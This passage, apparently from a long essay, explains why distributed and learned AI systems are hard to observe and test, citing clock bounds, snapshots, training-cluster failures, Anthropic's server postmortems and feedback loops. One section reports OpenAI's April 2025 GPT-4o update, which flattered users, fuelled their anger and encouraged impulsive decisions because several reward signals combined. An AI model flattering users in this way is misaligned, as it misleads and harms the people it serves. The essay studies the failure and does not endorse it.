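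Real clocks help up to a point. A typical quartz clock is accurate to about one part in a million, so it can drift by nearly a tenth of a second per day, and machines correct it by exchanging messages. Lamport proved that the remaining disagreement is at most about

$$\epsilon \approx d\,(2\kappa\tau + \xi),$$

where $d$ is the largest number of links between any two machines, $\kappa$ the drift rate, $\tau$ the time between messages and $\xi$ the unpredictable part of a message's delay. With two links, a message every 10 seconds and delays that vary by up to a millisecond, the bound is about 2.04 milliseconds, nearly all of it from the delays. To rule out wrong orderings, the disagreement has to be smaller than the time the fastest message takes. If that is a tenth of a millisecond, log entries a millisecond apart on two machines could have happened in either order.

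Lamport pointed out that a single computer with several processors has similar problems, because some of its events also occur in an unpredictable order. Comparing a distributed system with a workstation therefore slightly overstates the difference in this respect, although the workstation's operator can at least halt it and inspect the memory.

### Reading a shared budget

Two booking agents share a travel budget of 100 units. Agent A starts with all of it and passes 50 to agent B. An observer wants the total but can only ask one agent at a time.

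| When the observer reads | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before the transfer leaves, B after it arrives | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| B before the transfer arrives, A after it leaves | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Counting money in transit, the agents always have 100 units between them. Each agent's two answers are accurate. An operator who sees a total of 150 can't tell whether an agent has invented money or the readings were just badly timed.

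*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes a method that avoids such totals without stopping the system. The method uses markers, which are extra messages that do not affect the system's ordinary work.

1. One component records its own state. Before it sends anything else, it sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels.
2. A component that receives its first marker records its own state at once and records the channel that brought the marker as empty. It then sends markers along its own outgoing channels before any other message.
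3. If a marker reaches a component that has already recorded its state, the component records the contents of that channel as the messages that arrived after its own recording and before the marker.
4. When every component has received a marker on every incoming channel, the components send their records to one place.

Suppose B starts while the 50 units are on their way. B records 0 and sends a marker to A. A records 50 and sends a marker back, which travels behind the 50 units, so B receives the units first and records them as the contents of the channel. The total is $0 + 50 + 50 = 100$.

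The recorded state may still be one that the system was never in. Suppose agents A and B each hold 50 units. A records its 50, sends a marker and then sends 10 units to B. Before the marker arrives, B sends 20 units to A, so B records 30, and A records the 20 as in transit. The snapshot therefore shows A with 50, B with 30 and 20 in transit. The system was never in this state, because A had already sent its 10 units when B sent the 20. It would have been if B had sent its 20 before A sent its 10. Chandy and Lamport's general result is that the system could have passed through the recorded state between the start and end of the snapshot.

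The snapshot can detect any condition that lasts once it has begun, such as a deadlock, in which components wait for one another forever. Any deadlock it shows still exists when the snapshot finishes. If it shows none, there was no deadlock when the snapshot began, but one may have formed since. For a condition that comes and goes, such as a long queue, the snapshot shows only what may have been true recently.

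The snapshot method also requires every process to take part. Blanton (2026), in lecture slides on distributed systems, lists the method's assumptions, including that no process fails during the snapshot, no message gets lost, and messages on each channel arrive in order.

### Slow machines and dead machines

A program on one machine usually runs or stops as a whole. In a distributed system, some components can stop while the rest keep running, which engineers call partial failure. Suppose the assistant's model sends a payment instruction to a tool server and gets no reply for ten seconds. The server may have crashed before or just after charging the card, it may be busy, or the network may have lost its reply. The model copy can't distinguish these cases because it receives no reply in any of them. If it sends the instruction again, the client may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the employee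 may have no ticket.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that, in the setting it considers, no protocol that always avoids conflicting decisions can guarantee that a group of processes ever decides if even one of them might stop without warning. Each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and every process that reaches a decision must choose the same value. Both values must be possible outcomes, so the protocol can't simply always choose 0. Messages can take arbitrarily long but always arrive intact, and no process sends false ones. The processes have no shared clock and can't use time limits.

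The proof constructs a run in which the outcome stays open forever. If every starting position fixed the outcome, some would lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing one process's input at a time would turn a position of one kind into a position of the other, so two positions that differ only in the input of a single process $p$ would have different outcomes. But if $p$ stops at once, the other processes can't tell these two positions apart. They decide the same way in both, so at least one position didn't fix the outcome. Fischer and colleagues then prove that from any undecided point, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still leave the outcome open. It can repeat this indefinitely. No process fails in the resulting run, but the group never decides, because its protocol must allow for a failure that it can't distinguish from a delay.

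Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of agreement in practice. They wrote that their result calls for more realistic assumptions about timing, or for weaker requirements, such as requiring a decision only with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that works if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies while it runs, so the difficulty comes from processes dying partway through.

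Operators set a time limit and treat a machine as dead if it doesn't respond in time. Suppose 16,384 machines each answer a check every minute, and a healthy machine misses the limit once in a million checks. The operator would wrongly declare about 24 machines dead every day. A longer limit would reduce the false alarms, but real failures would go unnoticed for longer.

### How often something breaks

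If each machine fails once in five years on average, independently of the others, then among 16,384 machines a failure comes every

$$\frac{5 \times 8{,}766 \text{ hours}}{16{,}384} \approx 2.7 \text{ hours}.$$

Each of the 16,384 machines has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of failing on a given day, but the chance that none of them fails that day is about 1 in 8,000.

Meta's training run for Llama 3 in 2024 came close to this. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours, with hardware failures causing 78% of them. The agreement is partly luck, because the failure rate doesn't rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. *TrainMover* (2024) puts the mean time to failure at 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, so the job with 16 times as many GPUs failed only about three times as often. The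 job logs that Li and colleagues collected in 2014 showed a similar pattern.

Clusters have grown since. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. For 100,000 GPUs, it gives one failure every 18 minutes. If each server held eight GPUs, which is common, the smaller job's rate would predict one about every 50 minutes, so failures would have risen faster than the number of GPUs. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that counts only the links between servers and the network. If these links last five years on average, the first failure in a cluster of that size would come in under half an hour.

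When a GPU dies and the job stops, the operator knows that something is wrong, but other faults are less obvious. *Mycroft* (2025) describes gray failures, in which training halts without any immediate alert because, for instance, one exchange of data between GPUs is stuck. Other faults only slow the job down, and *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns due to network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, the training system ByteRobust detected 38,236 failures that were immediately apparent and 5,948 that were not, over three months on 9,600 GPUs. It found the second kind by watching for fivefold jumps in measures of the training itself, so it detected them only after they had affected the run.

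### Wrong numbers and no alarm

A damaged chip sometimes keeps running but gets a calculation wrong and reports no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Training combines the gradients of all the workers, so one machine's wrong number can reach all the others within one round.

*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. These figures include only the events that somebody noticed. An error large enough to ruin the run gets noticed eventually, but a small one may end up in the finished model.

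At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 of the 678 interruptions in their 32,000-GPU job to silent corruption and other numerical faults. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million, so the engineers worked out which server had held them and tested it.

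A chip in a cluster is no more likely to corrupt data silently than one in a workstation, but an operator with tens of thousands of chips should expect some to be faulty at any time. The operator must then find the faulty chips among the good ones after the wrong numbers have spread.

### Identical questions, different answers

On many services, an operator who reruns an input to check for a fault can get a different output even when nothing is broken. Rounded sums depend on the order of the additions, which is also why the assistant's two pools can disagree. If a computer keeps three significant digits, $1000 + 4$ rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets $1000 + 8$, which rounds to 1010.

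The order of the additions can vary even on identical chips. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes the variation in language models that are answering requests to the size of the batches in which a server processes those requests. Batch size affects how the GPU's programs, called kernels, divide up long sums. The number of people using the service can therefore alter an answer, although none of their text leaks into it. Many engineers had blamed the thousands of calculations that a GPU runs at once, supposing that the order depended on which finished first. But when Horace He multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, he got exactly the same result each time.

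He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using the setting that always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

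The remedy is a set of kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 texts were identical. To measure the slowdown, He had a smaller model write 1,000 short texts on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the new kernels, and 42 after he improved one of them. He had made little effort to speed them up, so the slowdown of about 60% may shrink. The kernels don't guarantee identical answers across different hardware or software versions, so the assistant's two pools could still give different answers. A repeatable answer can also be wrong. Most variations are harmless, like the two birthplaces, but in an agent one different word can lead to a different tool call.

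Small differences mattered more in He's experiment with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, one program generates the model's attempts at a task, and another adjusts the model's parameters according to how well those attempts went. The two programs round numbers differently, so the second learns from the attempts of a slightly different model than the one it is adjusting. Performance collapsed partway through training. It didn't collapse when he added a standard statistical correction, or when he made the two programs compute identical results, down to the last bit.

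Asynchronous training also varies between runs because workers can use out-of-date parameters, which Google accepted in its Downpour method. Suppose a parameter is 8, its gradient always equals its current value, and the step size is one half. If two workers take turns, the first lowers it from 8 to 4 and the second from 4 to 2. If both read it at 8, each subtracts 4, and it ends at 0. Only the timing differs between these two cases, so an operator can't recreate such a run without a record of when every update happened.

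### Three faults in Claude's servers

Between August and early September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers to some users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail, though it is Anthropic's own account. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access directly and through Amazon and Google.

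| Fault | Began | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts | Fix on 4 September, in place on all platforms by 18 September |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | Odd output, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

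The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unexpectedly sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. On Amazon's platform the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. About 30% of people who used the programming tool Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The router also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

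Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing error began, Anthropic announced in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The drop in the average score may also have been too small to detect. Suppose healthy servers get 90% of test questions right and the wrong servers get 50%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average score falls by about a third of a point, while chance alone typically moves the score on a 500-question test by 1.3 points. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the score falls by 6.4 points, which is hard to miss, provided the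 test questions pass through the same router as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

User reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Anthropic had no clear way to connect the reports to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited their access to the conversations that would have helped them reproduce the faults.

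The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. Claude is too large for one chip, so choosing the next token means comparing probabilities held on different chips. Some of these calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, and they could give different answers about which token was most likely. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for one symptom. In August 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the bug's behavior changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as well. It later switched to the exact method, which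 was slightly less efficient.

Running the service on many machines made the routing error possible, since a program on one machine has no router, and it made the other faults harder to see. A program on one machine could also have had the wrong setting, but every user would have been exposed to it and the cause would have been easier to find. The compiler bug is a less clear case, because compilers have bugs on single machines too, but this one occurred in code that coordinates several chips.

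### Restoring visibility inside one organisation

Engineers have good solutions to much of this problem when they own all the machines. Salpekar and colleagues built a tracing tool that collects records from every GPU in a training job every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, the tool traces which operations are waiting for which others until it finds the ones holding up the rest, then finds the GPUs responsible in the same way. If a job is only slow, the tool looks for the GPUs that spend the least time in shared operations, because those usually arrive last and keep the others waiting. A full analysis takes under five seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs. The team tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, all of them hangs in jobs of a few hundred GPUs. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and included it on a short list in the rest.

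To detect silent corruption, engineers run the same stretch of training on individual servers with every source of variation switched off. Healthy servers then produce identical results, so a server whose results differ is probably faulty. The test requires turning off some speed optimisations.

Checkpoints are saved copies of a model in training, from which training can resume after a failure. They are simple to make when training runs in lockstep, because all the GPUs finish a step together and can save their parts of the model at the same point. The step number works as a logical clock that every machine shares. With this kind of recovery, the 32,000-GPU job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

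When 100,000 GPUs train in lockstep, restarting takes up to 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues therefore let the healthy groups of GPUs continue while a failed group restarts. The returning group copies the current model from the others and contributes a gradient of zero in its first round, after which all groups are in the same state again. This cuts the delay to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80%. Tests on 256 GPUs found no significant loss of quality in the final model. However, the amount of data in each step now depends on which machines were down, so an operator would also need the history of failures to replay a run exactly.

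So although no observer has the whole state of a training cluster at one moment, this often does little harm. It matters more for a service like the assistant, where requests arrive at any time and the components don't synchronize at a common step. The operator can give each request an identifier that the router, model pools, index and tool servers all write to their logs, and can then reconstruct the request's path fairly well. But the operator can't trace what happens inside the booking agent, which runs on the travel company's machines. The operator's log shows only the message sent to the agent and the offer received.

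## Learned components that depend on one another

Even if every component that handles the cancelled Lisbon flight has passed its own tests, the operator still has to predict what will happen when one of them changes. The argument's third premise is that testing the components separately isn't enough to predict this. A document index and a safety filter are enough to test the premise, because it doesn't require components with goals of their own.

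Programmers handle this problem well in ordinary software by dividing a program into parts with interfaces, which specify what each part accepts and what it guarantees in return. A sorting routine, for example, is guaranteed to return the numbers it receives in ascending order. Programmers can use the routine without knowing how it works, and its maintainer can switch to a faster method without telling them. The guarantee is never quite complete, since some programs come to depend on a routine's speed or quirks, but it covers most of what other programs need.

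The operator can guarantee that the safety filter will answer "allow" or "block" within 50 milliseconds, but not that it will block every wrong payment and allow every right one. As Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they can't express the behaviour they want in program logic alone.

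A test score is a weak substitute for a guarantee. A filter that classifies 99% of test payments correctly may keep that score after its next update but get a different 1% wrong. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), a blog post on the retirement of AI models, points out that two models with identical benchmark results can differ enough to break a program that reads their output.

### How one change spreads

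Sculley and colleagues described several ways in which a change to one component affects others. One of these is entanglement, which occurs because how much a model learns to rely on each input depends on its other inputs. Suppose the safety filter judges whether a fare is reasonable by averaging two price feeds with independent errors. If the feeds are equally reliable, training gives each half the weight. If the variance of the first feed's errors then triples, the best weights become one quarter for the first feed and three quarters for the second, even though the second feed hasn't changed. Sculley and colleagues called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applied it to training settings and the choice of data as well as to inputs.

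A correction cascade begins when engineers correct a model's output with a second model instead of retraining the first. Suppose the model that ranks documents for the index scores German ones too low, and engineers add a small model that raises those scores for a German client. When another team later fixes the ranking model, the second model keeps raising scores that are now correct, and the client's answers get worse. After several such corrections, almost any improvement to the ranking model can damage the service. Engineers can avoid this by training the original model to distinguish the cases, or by doing the extra work of building a separate model for the client.

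Some components also have users that the operator doesn't know about, which Sculley and colleagues called undeclared consumers. A client's finance department might read the assistant's logs to forecast travel spending. If the operator changes what the logs record, the forecast breaks, and the operator could not have tested for this.

Search Engine Journal's *The Shortcut Behind Some AI Optimization Tools* (2026) describes how tools sold by several companies depended on an undocumented field in the traffic between ChatGPT and the user's browser. When ChatGPT searches the web, it splits a question into several narrower searches, and the field listed them. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, and within days practitioners noticed that the field had disappeared. The tools had lost their main source of data, and it was unclear whether OpenAI had removed the field on purpose. Engineers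 can prevent such dependence by restricting access to a model's output, but they have to do so before anyone starts relying on it.

Unstable data dependencies arise when one component learns from another that keeps changing. Suppose the booking agent's estimates of the chance of a delay are always ten percentage points too high, and the assistant's planning model has learned to subtract ten. If the travel company corrects the estimates without telling anyone, the planning model will still subtract ten, so the correction will make the assistant worse. The operator could keep a frozen copy of the old version until it has checked the new one, but the copy goes out of date and somebody has to maintain it.

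All of this can happen on one workstation, but distribution makes unknown users and unannounced changes more likely, because anyone with access to a network service can build on it, and its owner can replace it without changing anything on the users' machines.

### When a supplier replaces the model

In spring 2025, developers could request the March 25 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a name ending in 03-25. After Google released a version dated 05-06, one developer found that the May version was answering requests for the March one, even though the developer's own program had not changed. The developer posted the evidence in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

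The change affected products built on the model. In *Discussion of gemini-2.5-pro-05-06*, on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, one user wrote that the new version misunderstood tasks they had given the model before. When the user asked for the March version, another replied that Google redirected requests to the latest one. A thread titled *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* concerned an app that had depended on the old behaviour. One contributor conceded that Google's policy for preview models may have allowed the switch.

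These are user complaints, and nobody in the threads ran a controlled comparison. But Google accepted part of the criticism. *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a repost of a news report, reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the June version closed the gap on "03-25 regressions".

*Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) collects some researchers' measurements of similar effects. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of GPT-4 from March and June 2023. The share of the code GPT-4 generated that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, because the later version added formatting that broke the programs receiving it, though a person reading the code might have seen nothing wrong. In 2024, Wanqin Ma, Chenyang Yang and Christian Kästner found that 58.8% of their combinations of prompt and model lost accuracy after an update, and that about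 70% of those losses exceeded five percentage points. Panin is arguing that companies should run their own models, and the GPT-4 figures are old, but neither point changes how an update can suit most customers and still break a prompt tuned to the previous version.

### Ten components that are each 99% reliable

Suppose a request passes through ten components, each right 99% of the time, and the answer is right only if all ten are. If their errors are independent, the chance of a right answer is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$, so nearly one answer in ten is wrong. The figure can differ if the errors share causes.

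| How the errors fall | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No two components ever err on the same request | 90.0% |
| Errors are independent | 90.4% |
| All errors occur on one request in ten, where each component errs 10% of the time | 93.5% |
| All ten components err on the same requests | 99.0% |

The 93.5% case could come from an unfamiliar type of document that appears in a tenth of requests. Each component still scores 99% overall, and the service is right more often than it would be if the components' errors were independent. But each component is right only 90% of the time on these documents, so the service answers only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of those requests correctly. A client that uses this type of document every day gets wrong answers on most of them, even though the operator's average looks healthy. Shared causes of error also do more harm when one component is supposed to catch another's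 mistakes, since both may fail on the same requests.

The table also limits the third premise. If all ten components are right 99% of the time inside the running service, the service is right at least 90% of the time, however the errors overlap. Tests of the components would then be a useful guide to the whole service. They become less reliable when a component's error rate in the running service differs from its rate in tests, which can easily happen in a chain of learned components because each receives the previous one's output. If a change near the start of the chain lowers all ten components from 99% to 95%, and their errors are independent, only 60% of answers are right.

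### Models that influence their own data

A learned component can also change the data it later learns from. Sculley and colleagues called this a direct feedback loop and distinguished it from a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other through their effects on the world.

If the assistant's safety filter learns from the outcomes of past payments, it influences its own training data, creating a direct feedback loop. A blocked payment has no outcome, so if the filter wrongly blocks every booking with a small airline, it never receives the examples that would correct it. The operator can let through a small random share of the payments the filter would block, or keep some of the data free of the filter's influence.

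Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining converges despite such a loop. Their example is a bank that predicts a borrower will probably default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose the true risk is 5% plus half the predicted risk. If the bank first predicts 5%, it observes a 7.5% default rate. It retrains and predicts 7.5%, then observes 8.75%, and so on towards 10%, where prediction and outcome agree. If the true risk is instead 5% plus 1.2 times the predicted risk, the predictions begin 5%, 11%, 18.2%, 26.8% and reach 100% after eight rounds of retraining.

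The general result covers models with many parameters. Let $\theta$ be the parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using them, and $\ell$ the prediction error. Each round of retraining fits the model to the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

Three numbers decide what happens. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. The curvature $\gamma$ measures how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and $\beta$ limits how fast the error's gradient can change when the parameters or the data do. Perdomo and colleagues proved that

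$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, each round of retraining brings any two starting points closer together, so retraining converges to a single stable model. For the squared error in the bank example, $\beta = \gamma$ and the threshold is 1, so retraining converges with a response of one half but not with a response of 1.2. The condition can't be relaxed in general, because there are cases at or above the threshold in which retraining never converges.

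If people change their behavior abruptly when a prediction crosses a threshold, there may be no stable model. Suppose the assistant predicts whether the morning train will be crowded, and employees avoid it whenever the prediction is one half or more. If the model predicts 1, the train is empty, so the retrained model predicts 0. Everyone then takes the train, and the next model predicts 1. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example of this alternation. Retraining more often, the usual remedy for out-of-date predictions, would only make the predictions alternate faster.

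Retraining may also settle somewhere undesirable. At 10% the bank's predictions are perfectly calibrated, so checking their accuracy reveals no problem, yet half of the risk comes from the bank's own response to its predictions. The theorem also requires an error function with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which large neural networks generally lack. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. Retraining may still converge in such cases, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results for language models that resemble the earlier ones.

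### Two stable programs that are unstable together

Hidden loops can be unstable even if each program behaves well alone. Suppose one program sets its output to $x = c + ay$ and another sets its output to $y = d + bx$, where the gains $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each responds to the other. If an engineer holds $y$ fixed, $x$ goes straight to $c + ay$ and stays there, whatever the value of $a$. The same is true of $y$ when $x$ is fixed. When the programs run together, a disturbance of size 1 in $x$ changes $y$ by $b$, which changes $x$ by $ab$. After $n$ rounds the disturbance has size $(ab)^n$, so it grows if $|ab| > 1$.

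With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$, the product is 0.75 and the disturbance dies away. If $b$ is 3 instead, the product is 1.5 and the disturbance grows more than fiftyfold in ten rounds. An engineer who knows that the programs are connected and has measured both gains can predict this growth by multiplying them, but a test that only checks whether each program settles on its own can't reveal it.

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each setting the price of the same book based on the other's price. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a colleague of Eisen's went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, and found two new copies on sale for more than a million dollars each. Eisen worked out the rules by watching the page. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price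 at 1.270589 times profnath's.

Each rule is stable if the other seller's price stays still. If bordeebook had held its price at \$100, profnath would have charged \$99.83 indefinitely, and if profnath had held at \$100, bordeebook would have charged \$127.06. Together the multipliers give

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684,$$

so both prices rose by nearly 27% a day. At that rate, a price of \$135 passes \$23 million in about 51 days. The peak, on 18 April, was \$23,698,655.93 plus \$3.99 for shipping. The next day, profnath's price fell to \$106.23, and bordeebook soon followed with \$134.97, which is again 1.27059 times as much.

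Both rules had a plausible purpose. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor, and that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a margin to buy one if somebody ordered it. As far as he could tell, the programs applied fixed multipliers and learned nothing, so this kind of failure doesn't require learning. But learning makes the gains harder to know, because they can change with every retraining. Separate ownership also makes them harder to know, since neither seller had any reason to tell the other its rule.

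### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Changes can also interact inside a single model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

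OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers often tested many small adjustments independently, then combined them into one model and evaluated it before release. The update it discusses included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

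One change added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer 1 point ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 1 point ahead, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

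OpenAI tested the combined model as well as its parts before this failure. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. Testing the combined model didn't prevent the failure because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the quality that had changed. The case is evidence that improvements can combine badly, but it involves only one model, so it provides little evidence about the effect of spreading components over many machines.

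A later case at Anthropic resembles the assistant more closely. In March and April 2026, users of the programming tool Claude Code complained that it had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made three separate changes to the software around the model, while the model's parameters had stayed the same. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning after a session had been idle, and added an instruction to write more briefly.

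Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Some of the harm was additive, but Anthropic found that the instruction to be brief had reduced code quality in combination with other prompt changes. At first, neither the company's own use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Anthropic had corrected all three by 20 April.

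### Contracts, staged releases and whole-system tests

A contract between components can specify the format of a message, the time allowed for a reply and the version of the model that produces the reply. Automatic format checks would catch code with unreadable additions, but not a correctly formatted reply that promises an employee the wrong hotel.

Customers can prevent silent replacement by fixing the model version, if the supplier allows it. According to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, Anthropic documents its dated or numbered model names as frozen snapshots, whereas OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna names stand for levels of capability, and the model behind each can change. Frozen versions are also retired eventually. Anthropic gives sixty days' notice, and it retired Claude Opus 4.1 less than a year after release. Most requests to a retired model simply fail, which is inconvenient but easy to notice.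 Google will be an exception from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). It will send requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones, so customers' programs will keep running but with different answers and costs. Fixing the version also doesn't prevent changes elsewhere in the supplier's system. In 2025, a routing error at Anthropic changed the answers of a model whose name stayed the same.

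In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for trouble before releasing it more widely. This works well for finding large, immediate faults but poorly for rare ones. If the assistant handles 100,000 requests a day and 1% go to the new version, a fault that affects one request in 10,000 will appear about once every ten days. Staged releases can also miss feedback that depends on scale. If the assistant recommends the quiet morning train to 1% of employees, the train stays quiet and the recommendation looks excellent. The recommendation fails only when all employees receive it and crowd the train.

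Whole-system tests run complete requests through all the components, so they can catch a correction that no longer fits or a prompt that doesn't work as intended with a new model. But they cover only the combinations that engineers try. Testing ten optional changes one at a time takes ten tests, but there are 1,013 ways to combine two or more of them. Engineers can run fewer tests by trying only the combination they intend to release, as OpenAI did, but then they can't tell from a bad result which changes caused it. The assistant's operator also can't prevent changes to the booking agent, and a test that passes on Monday is weak evidence about the version that the travel company installs on Tuesday.

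Sculley and colleagues concluded that testing both individual components and the complete system is not enough when the world keeps changing, and they recommended monitoring the live service with automatic responses. One measure compares how often the model predicts each outcome with how often it occurs. Another limits what the system may do before a person has to review it, and operators can set such a limit without knowing how the components interact. If the Amazon spiral had started from an ordinary price, a ceiling of \$1,000 on any book would have stopped it in its second week, even if neither seller knew that the other's program existed. A limit like this would not catch a wrong \$150 hotel payment, because that amount is normal for a booking.

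## Data owners and the limits they place on the operator

The assistant's operator might train the safety filter on past bookings to catch wrong payments that fall below any sensible limit. Those bookings belong to the client companies and concern their employees. If a client wants to keep its bookings private, the operator can't check what the filter is learning from. If the client withdraws them later, the operator has to change a filter that is already running. A client may also allow some uses and forbid others, and this determines which inputs the operator can give the filter.

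The argument's fourth premise is that some of the inputs and parts belong to others. These owners can make the same claims on a program that runs on one workstation, so the premise matters here only where spreading the data or the training over many machines makes the claims harder to meet.

### Learning from data without looking at it

Differential privacy is a measure of how much a computation's output can reveal about one person. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be a computation that includes some randomness. $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

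$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ the output would not depend on anybody's data, so the computation would be perfectly private and useless.

Suppose the operator wants to know how many employees have booked a hotel against company policy. Each employee's device gives the true answer with probability ¾ and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who broke the policy as from someone who didn't, so $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$ and $\varepsilon \approx 1.1$. If 10% broke it, 30% will answer "yes", and the operator can work back from 30% to 10%. With 10,000 employees, the estimate is typically off by 0.9 percentage points. But a "yes" from one employee raises the chance that they broke the policy only from 10% to 25%.

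At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the device reports the true answer 52.5% of the time. The estimate from the same 10,000 employees is typically off by 10 points, as much as the quantity the operator wants to measure. With enough people, the operator can learn about the group, but can't use these answers to find the employees whose bookings need correcting.

Federated learning protects data by leaving it where it is. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it for mobile phones, but client companies could use it too. One round goes like this:

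1. **Send.** The server picks a random share of the participants and sends them the current model $w_t$.
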